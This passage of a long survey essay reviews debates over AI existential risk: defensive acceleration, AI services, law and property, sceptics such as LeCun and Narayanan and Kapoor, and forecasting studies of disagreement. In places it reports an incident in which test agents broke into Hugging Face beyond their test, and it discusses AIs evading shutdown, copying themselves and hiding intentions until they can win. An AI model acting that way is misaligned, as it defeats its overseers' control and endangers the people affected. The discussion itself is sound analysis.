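Sandberg distinguishes threats that need central control from those that decentralised defence can handle. Nuclear weapons need central control because markets and private initiative can't protect a city from a bomb. Antivirus companies and "white-hat" hackers, who look for security flaws so that somebody can fix them, keep the damage from computer viruses tolerable without anyone being in charge. He suggests that AI may lie somewhere in between.

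Whether imperfect safety is enough depends largely on how much damage the first successful attack does. Antivirus companies learn from attacks that succeed, and the computers they failed to protect can be replaced. AI-assisted fraud is similar, since banks can study the first thousand cases and block later ones. A superintelligence that could take over the world would be more like a nuclear weapon, or worse, because nobody would be left to learn from the attack.

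In the near term, Sandberg worries more about people using AI to do harm than about superintelligence. According to Stellar Moments, he described in January how a language model had helped him get far enough towards a biological weapon to alarm a biosecurity researcher. Aligning an AI with its user's wishes doesn't protect against such misuse, because an obedient AI would help a murderer as readily as a doctor. Yudkowsky's "Moore's Law of Mad Science" is that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

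Mindplex reports that the reply to this was to propose a "technological immune system", with vaccines against biological attacks and "lawyer bots" against dangers from AI. It would not need to identify every malicious person in advance, but it would have to be ready before one of them succeeded.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned a similar idea into a programme, which he calls "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (2025). He argues that people should speed up technology but favour inventions that are better for defence than for attack. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) gives examples that include better fortifications, the Starlink satellite network and new vaccine platforms.

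These technologies protect people by making attacks harder and less damaging, whoever the attacker is. A vaccine works equally well whether a virus came from a bat, a terrorist or an AI. It also doesn't depend on anyone having trained an AI well, so it is a good candidate for the kind of independent layer that Sandberg needs.

Defensive acceleration could fail because attackers need only one weapon that works, while defenders need protection against all of them. Defenders also need that protection in time, and although an AI might design a vaccine in a day, factories would still have to make billions of doses. The AI that designs the vaccine may be just as good at designing viruses, and if AI is decentralised, attackers will have it too. A superintelligence could also attack in a way that nobody had prepared for.

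Buterin doesn't think defence alone is enough. In 2024 Wiblin and Harris summarised his view as rejecting a slowdown or pause in AI. By January 2025 he was writing that superintelligence might be only five years away and that "we can't just accelerate the good", as Bitcoinist quotes him. Coinlive describes his further proposals to make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm and to create a global "soft pause" through industrial computing hardware. A soft pause is central control, so in Sandberg's terms Buterin treats AI partly as a computer virus and partly as a bomb.

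### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, would rather not build a dangerous AI opponent at all. Researchers had usually pictured superintelligence as a single rational mind with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead describes a large collection of AI services that could together do everything such a mind could do. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

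For example, a company developing a drug might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict their side effects and a third to plan the trials, with people approving each step. The service that proposes molecules has no reason to seize a power station or resist being switched off, because its job ends when it delivers the list. Instrumental convergence applies to agents with open-ended goals, so Drexler aims to get superhuman results without giving any system such a goal.

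Relying on AI services instead of agents could fail if someone built an agent anyway. Having people approve each step slows the work, so a company that let one AI run the whole project might finish first. Companies already sell agents for this reason. Alexander (2019), *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, also warns that malicious people could misuse the services. A service that proposes molecules will propose poisons if someone asks and no safeguard prevents it.

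Very capable systems may also not stay free of goals. Dung and Mai raise this concern about "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but not act. They think agency may emerge naturally, perhaps almost inevitably, once a system is capable enough. They also expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong reason not to use it. Companies would have less reason to avoid Drexler's services if these turned out to be as profitable as agents, but no one can guarantee that.

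### Law, property and competition

Robin Hanson also expects many AIs, but he doesn't mind if some are agents. *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him as saying that the most likely future "looks like lawful capitalism". In that future, many organisations supply many AIs, and the best AI in each area has rivals that are nearly as good. Competition and the law push suppliers to make their AIs behave.

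*Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways...?* illustrates the mechanism with a household robot. Its owner asks it to put a knife in the dishwasher, and it stabs the owner instead. The family sues the manufacturer and buys a different brand next time. After enough lawsuits and lost sales, manufacturers will make robots that don't stab people.

Legal liability works best for accidents that are small and frequent. A court can't make a company pay more than it owns, so the company has little more to fear from killing a million people than from killing a thousand. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A robot's mistake also leaves the courts working, whereas a sufficiently powerful AI might bypass the legal system, take it over or destroy it. And competition restrains an AI only while it has rivals of similar ability, which is one reason Hanson and Yudkowsky have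 argued for so long about how sudden takeoff will be.

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that under present law, people and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack gives the attacker 5 and the victim nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1. Both sides therefore attack, even though both would be better off with peace.

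The proposed remedy is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AIs would then both gain from continued trade, which a war would end. If future trade added 3 to the value of peace, each side would get 6 from keeping the peace and 5 from a surprise attack. Peace would still be fragile, because a side that expected an attack would do better to attack too. It would fail if the AI became strong enough to win easily and no longer needed to trade with humans, since an attack might then be worth far more than 6.

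Hanson's argument for relying on property has to hold even when people have nothing useful to trade. The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his comparison with choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to offer and mostly need the locals to respect their property. He thinks humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" for a long time if robots applied their own laws to people.

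The comparison leaves out one reason retired people are safe, which is that the locals expect to grow old and so have a personal interest in a rule that protects pensioners. Robots that seized human property might worry that other robots would seize theirs next, as Hanson's argument requires. But like colonists who respected only one another's property, they could make an exception for humans without putting themselves at risk, because no robot would expect to become human.

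## The case that the danger is exaggerated or the question badly put

Sandberg's safeguards and Hanson's property law address a danger that some people consider very unlikely. Other critics don't say how likely it is, but complain that talking about it distracts people from harm AI does now, such as biased software and faked videos. These claims need different evidence, because showing that the danger gets too much attention would not show that it is unlikely. Some critics also think the idea of "superintelligence" is too confused to ask sensible questions about.

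### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In a social media post reported by the technology news site The Decoder while he was still at Meta, he argued that people wrongly equate intelligence with dominance. The smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. Some people want to dominate others because humans evolved as a hierarchical social species. An AI has no such ancestry, so on this view it needn't have that drive unless engineers build it in.

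LeCun expects future AI systems to pursue objectives within built-in guardrails, according to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his talks. He compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he expects that even if AI systems became better than scientists at research, people would remain "their boss" and keep telling the systems what to work on.

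LeCun's point about ambition answers a common fear, but not MIRI's, because MIRI's ball-pushing machine would resist being shut down without any wish to dominate. LeCun's own design makes MIRI's concern more relevant, because he wants a machine that takes a target state and searches for actions that will bring it about. That sounds more like the chess program Stockfish than a chatbot. The guardrails would have to block every harmful route to the target, including those no engineer had thought of.

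### Whether language models are a dead end

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he doesn't think language models will do so. Language models can learn to predict the next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody can predict every pixel of a video in the same way. He thinks a system that learns from the physical world must ignore most of the detail, much as an engineer predicts the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

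He also says that a pure language model can't plan properly because it has no "world model", a component that predicts the results of an action. Developers also can't train it on every question people might ask, so it can suddenly look stupid when somebody asks a familiar question in an unfamiliar way. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accepts that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding. In January 2026, Max More made the related claim that language models were reaching their limits.

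Later results count against More's claim. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, collected several of them in late November in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the software tasks, in skilled human working time, that leading AI systems complete half the time. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three or four months since 2024. At the slower rate it would grow a little over threefold in a year, and at the faster rate eight- to sixteenfold.

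More strikingly, Williams reports that in the same week a mathematician at Anthropic announced he had worked with Claude, the company's language model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams says others have independently verified the proof. Some earlier doubts about AI had already proved wrong. In 2022, forecasters with good records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

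These results are weaker evidence against LeCun. He told Manyika that computers can check proofs and run programs, which lets a system rate its own attempts. His objections are therefore weakest in mathematics and coding, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that a robot could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. He also says that systems which generate many answers and select the best are no longer pure language models. His prediction about pure language models may therefore remain true almost regardless of what commercial systems achieve. For safety, though, it hardly matters whether a machine that could take over the world is a pure language model.

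Even if LeCun were right, the danger would not be remote. Digital Watch reports that he thinks designs other than language models could reach human level within five to ten years. He is more doubtful about superintelligence. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that when asked in February 2026 whether it would arrive soon, he replied "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime. A dead end for language models would also be bad for More, because it would delay any cure for ageing that depends on AGI.

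### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products, and think each stage has its own speed limits. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the technology improves quickly.

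Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Institutions can be even slower to adopt new technology. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

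The two men also separate intelligence from power. Many limits on what an AI can do lie outside it, such as the law or its access to other systems, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore expect people to control AI without first solving alignment, and say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and think drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

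*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would protect many jobs, but it would do less to stop an AI that broke out of a laboratory, because such an AI wouldn't need anyone to adopt it.

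Narayanan and Kapoor claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. An incident in July 2026 is a problem for this claim. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people noticed within days, and that isolating tests better is ordinary engineering. That is a fair answer for this incident, but not for an AI that could do irreparable damage in those few days.

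In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make two predictions that would help test their view. They don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Much of what decides an election is unpredictable, and they think good human forecasters are already near the limit of what can be forecast. The second prediction covers only persuasion that works against people's own interests, so an AI could win every debate it entered without refuting it. Even if both predictions came true, people might still lose to an AI that was better at hacking or designing weapons.

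Their view is most vulnerable to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 they said this wouldn't produce superintelligence, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk given in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example.

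The evidence is mixed on how close that is. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which draws on two case studies. Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In November, however, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025. According to Williams, METR thinks AI itself is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This isn't yet the discontinuity Narayanan described, and faster work in the laboratory might still meet obstacles outside it.

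In Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still includes threats to humanity's existence among the "valid things to worry about". Williams thinks that none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, and that even the best show only that change will be slower and smaller than alarmed people expect.

### The objections people usually hear

Much scepticism in the press rests on shorter arguments. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three of them in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found none convincing. The team isn't neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023, but readers can check each step of the paper's reasoning.

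Some argue that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They could refuse to build it, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. The AI would also depend on people for power and chips until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself, hack into weapons systems and manipulate people, so the only promising chance to stop it comes before anyone builds it. People would then have to recognise the danger and agree to stop, and no leading company joined the pause in 2023.

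This is a good reply to someone who accepts that superintelligence is possible but expects to be able to unplug it. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because Swoboda and colleagues infer most of the machine's powers from a definition of superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence alone would bring such powers.

Another argument is that the real problem is human failings such as recklessness, malice and belief in hype, and that if people dealt with those, they would have little need to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues agree that better behaviour would reduce many risks. But if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the argument is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. People may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter.

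Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the doomsday story becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity." AI might well help with pandemics or asteroids. But even if AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, the risk of destruction could still be too high to accept.

The third argument that Swoboda and colleagues examined is about distraction and doesn't address the size of the risk. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* focuses instead on who checks an AI's outputs and who is accountable for them, since an unreliable system with too much access can do great harm without any ambitions of its own.

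Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms would have to show that it changes what companies or politicians do, and that present harms get less attention as a result. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of either. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Searches for AI ethics held steady or grew, and a later survey experiment produced no evidence that reading about extinction made people care less about present harms.

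The broad claim of distraction therefore looks wrong, at least for public attention and legislation. A narrower version still holds, because some choices do conflict. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased material from training data, which might help people now but do nothing to prevent extinction. Researchers' time is limited, so work on one problem leaves less time for the other.

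### Who set the terms

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that fear of rogue minds and hope of utopia both rest on "broken metaphors" that misdirect public concern and the law. President Trump had just told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Better terms might well lead to better laws, but the Hugging Face break-in, which Sinha names as one cause of that month's alarm, was a real break-in regardless of what people called the software.

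Gebru and Torres have a more specific explanation for the way people talk about AI. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that they consider closely connected:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism, the belief that superintelligence is coming and that people should help bring it about safely
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through space
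- rationalism, here meaning the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations

They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same circle produced both the race for superintelligence and the alarm about it. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, says that the circle's members wanted a future of digital "posthumans" among the stars and saw superintelligence as the best way to get there, but then realised that it might kill everyone. The obvious answer was to ban it, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had more or less proposed for several technologies in 2000. A ban would have meant giving up the utopia, so they founded the field of AI safety instead. On this account, they made people ask how to build superintelligence safely before anyone had agreed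 that it should exist.

Yudkowsky's early efforts to bring about the Singularity partly support this account. But Torres goes too far in saying that an existential catastrophe means any failure to reach this utopia. Bostrom's 2002 definition also covers ordinary extinction, which people can fear without wanting to become digital. Yudkowsky also now supports the ban that Torres says he found unacceptable, although he hopes it will be temporary.

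Critics of the acronym reply that where an idea came from doesn't decide whether it is true. The history of the Extropians isn't evidence about whether a trained machine would resist being switched off. Origins do matter when the evidence is expert opinion. If one movement had recruited and funded most of the worried experts, their agreement would count for less than if they had reached it separately. Hinton is a useful case because he came to the subject through decades of work on neural networks.

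Others complain that the grouping obscures real disagreements. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, though he was apparently supposed to be great friends with them. Many effective altruists mainly want to help the poor. Torres can answer that people who disagree about the means may still share a goal, which is largely true of More and Yudkowsky. But the two would give a government opposite advice on whether to allow superintelligence.

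## What studies have found about the causes of the disagreement

People on each side of this debate often suspect that the other side hasn't understood the arguments. Researchers have tested this and other explanations for the disagreement. One team had sceptics and worried experts argue for two months, another used language models to compare what podcast guests had said, and a researcher in Cambridge surveyed AI experts about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety.

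### Two months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had too little time or hadn't heard the best arguments, so the institute ran another study in April and May 2023.

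*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the second attempt, and *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed paper on it in 2025. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned participants. For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31.

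Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual, covering only extinction and a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It therefore excluded a permanent tyranny over billions of people.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The arguments probably account for only part of these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

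People who argue in this way sometimes change their minds. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and most of the rest said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the participants in 2023 relied mostly on arguments about the distant future.

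Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The two cases partly mirrored each other, with sceptics saying that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group saying that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Harms's objection about the "multiple stage fallacy" applies to both, so neither case can resolve much of the disagreement unless the two sides agree on which steps are needed.

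Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance to persuasion meant. One forecaster argued that a long argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade careful, intelligent people. Another participant pointed out that the institute had chosen these people for their scepticism. The forecaster replied that the superforecasters in 2022 had not been chosen for scepticism and had not been persuaded either.

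The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which superforecasters had expected in 2035 and experts in 2030. These results are a reason for caution about both groups, and they weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over experts on AI, though they don't show that either group is wrong about extinction.

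### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which here meant events by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. A good crux is informative and has a reasonable chance of happening. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, their estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to about 16%. By the study's standards, this event would be a fairly good crux.

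The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. Because they are medians, the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / doesn't | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
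| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group say there is a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
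| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The METR question narrowed the disagreement most. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning its answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Participants expected little or no narrowing from many popular topics, including economic growth and whether AI could write academic articles and successful apps.

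No single question could have closed much of the gap, because the sceptics were so confident that the risk was low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%, since the average of their possible future estimates has to equal their present one. Even after a positive finding from METR, the median sceptic's estimate would be only 1%.

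The two sides mostly cared about different questions. Concerned participants wanted to know about alignment research, while sceptics wanted evidence that AI seeks power in practice or that a technology able to kill everyone was on its way. For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes position has probably learned something, but it could also keep both groups from changing their views if everyone waits for someone else to do so first.

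Most of the questions run until 2030, and by late November 2026 nobody appeared to have announced an official answer to any of them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is relevant to the METR question but doesn't answer it, because breaking into a company is different from an AI copying itself and surviving attempts to shut it down. People may also dispute the answer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI could "evade shutdown" by renting computers from several cloud companies, so that a copy always survived, or would have to break into secure data centres, which is much harder.

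The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November may help answer another of the questions, whether AI would solve new mathematical problems. The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. A positive answer would barely change the sceptics' risk estimate and would lower the concerned group's slightly, from about 24% to 20%. A result that surprises both groups can therefore do little to bring them closer.

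The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

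Much of the dispute is therefore about how much time people have. The dispute may also matter less to policy than one would expect from the estimates, because several sceptics considered even a 1% risk far too high. One thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same response as a 25% chance.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues compared people who had never argued with each other. They took nearly every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026 and had two language models independently extract each guest's arguments about AI. A third model compared their results and made the final decision. The models sorted every premise into one of five kinds, including claims about cause and effect, forecasts and value judgments.

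Guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. In those pairs, they looked for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement. If each kind of claim led to root disagreements in proportion to how often people made it, the two columns below would match.

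| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5.5% | about 4.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. They agree about the state of present technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. The models found three root disagreements between them:

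- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether a large number of good AIs could make catastrophic failures recoverable (cause and effect)
- whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to failures that leave no second chance (fact)

Four other disagreements would disappear if the two men agreed about the pace of improvement. The third item is an odd example of a factual dispute, since Yampolskiy doubts that the history is a good guide to superintelligence and doesn't need to deny the history itself. If the models often classified such judgments as facts, then disputes about present facts are even rarer than the table suggests.

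Across the whole podcast, the most common pessimistic story, told by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Ten speakers gave the most common optimistic answer, that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon. Others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it doesn't evolve. Koçak and colleagues see a general conflict here between people who think of AI as a designed product and people who think its abilities and failures emerge in ways nobody can foresee.

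The method has weaknesses. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they didn't check how well the models had classified disagreements. The many thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, although the researchers allowed for this in their margins of error. Fridman also chose the guests, and people don't always state their real reasons in an interview.

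Value judgments are especially hard to identify because speakers left 42.5% of them unstated, and the models had to infer them. But the same method found that value judgments made up about a third of disagreements about AI companions, where people argue over whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person. The method can therefore detect disputes about values when they are prominent. The 2023 experiment also supports the result, because its participants argued directly for two months and didn't uncover a basic moral conflict either.

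### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports on a survey sent to 1,090 people with experience in AI, of whom 111 (10%) replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. Their answers tended to cluster around two views. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could simply switch them off. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

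The difference was largest between safety researchers and everyone else. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while academics gave 2.93. But only about ten safety researchers took part, and most had been on the same Cambridge fellowship programme as Field.

The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and still worth working on.

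Many respondents knew little about the theory of AI safety. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, which conflicts with the statement in Field's abstract that only 21% had heard of it. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with AI safety concepts, and Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risk should start by explaining them.

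Explanation may help some people, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sceptics of 2023 had read the arguments, had questioned experts and could explain instrumental convergence, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The survey's response rate was also low, so people with strong opinions about AI risk may be overrepresented.

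### How the question changes the answer

Survey estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their users intended. The median of 44 answers was 30%. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group of 2,778 published AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%.

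The wording of the question also affects the estimates. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the figure different respondents gave for the broader question, even though the broader question includes every case covered by the narrower one. This suggests that mentioning a particular cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

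Members of the public can give very different estimates depending on how they are asked. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says his team asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. When people gave a percentage, the median was about 5%. When others first saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in the form "one in so many", the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

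People who write "5%" may just mean that something is unlikely, and many would find it awkward to write 0.00001%. Experts are more used to probabilities, but their estimates can be imprecise too. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the METR question twice in slightly different words, first for a ten-minute forecast and then for one that took about an hour. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe after a positive finding was 0.25% the first time and 1% the second.

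Question wording can't explain the whole gap between the concerned group and the sceptics, because both groups answered the same questions and also gave different reasons. But it makes comparisons between surveys unreliable, and it is a problem for any calculation that starts with somebody's P(doom), as Bostrom's does.

Some researchers now ask about a wider range of dangers than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the views of 272 international experts. For most of the risks, they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. These findings may be more useful to a regulator than a single estimate of the risk of extinction, though they don't explain why Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree.

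### Which disagreements matter most

The findings are a poor guide to disputes over whether machines should replace people, because those disputes are about values. Koçak and colleagues could assume that LeCun and Yampolskiy both rejected human extinction, but Moravec might welcome a future in which machines had peacefully replaced people. The definition of catastrophe used in 2023 would include that future if AI caused it, no matter how happy the machines were.

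For the rest of the debate, Rosenberg and colleagues identify four long-term disagreements about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Disagreement about how hard it would be to kill everyone can't explain most of the gap, because when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group still put the probability at 32% and the sceptics at 1%.

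The speed of progress matters mainly because it affects whether people will have time to correct mistakes, which is also the main point on which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree. Whether AI will develop dangerous goals depends largely on what training produces, and Field's two clusters disagree about this, as do the podcast guests. Experiments and incidents can provide evidence on both questions.

Society's response is harder to study, but it includes the policy Yudkowsky wants most. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 9% if governments enforced an international pause in AI research for at least six months, and about 22% if they didn't. The two groups put the chance of such a pause by 2030 at 5% and 3%. These estimates leave out the harm a pause could do, so they don't show whether it would be worth the lives More thinks it would lose.

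## Whether there will be time to correct mistakes

People who expect AI to improve gradually think there will be enough time to correct mistakes without a pause, because engineers can find out what goes wrong with each system and fix it before they build the next. Suppose engineers need six months to trace and correct a dangerous failure. The correction will be ready long before the next generation of AI if generations arrive two years apart. But if a new one arrives every month, six more will be running by the time the correction is ready, and the latest may be able to stop anyone from correcting it.

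The size of each step between AI systems matters as well as the speed of progress, because lessons from one system apply best to similar systems. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. An AI that hid its intentions until it could win would give little warning, however slowly it reached that point. But slow progress would give people years to get better at detecting hidden intentions, so speed still affects their chances of catching such an AI in time.

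### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated it again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for a takeoff so sudden that one AI project gets far ahead of the rest of the world.

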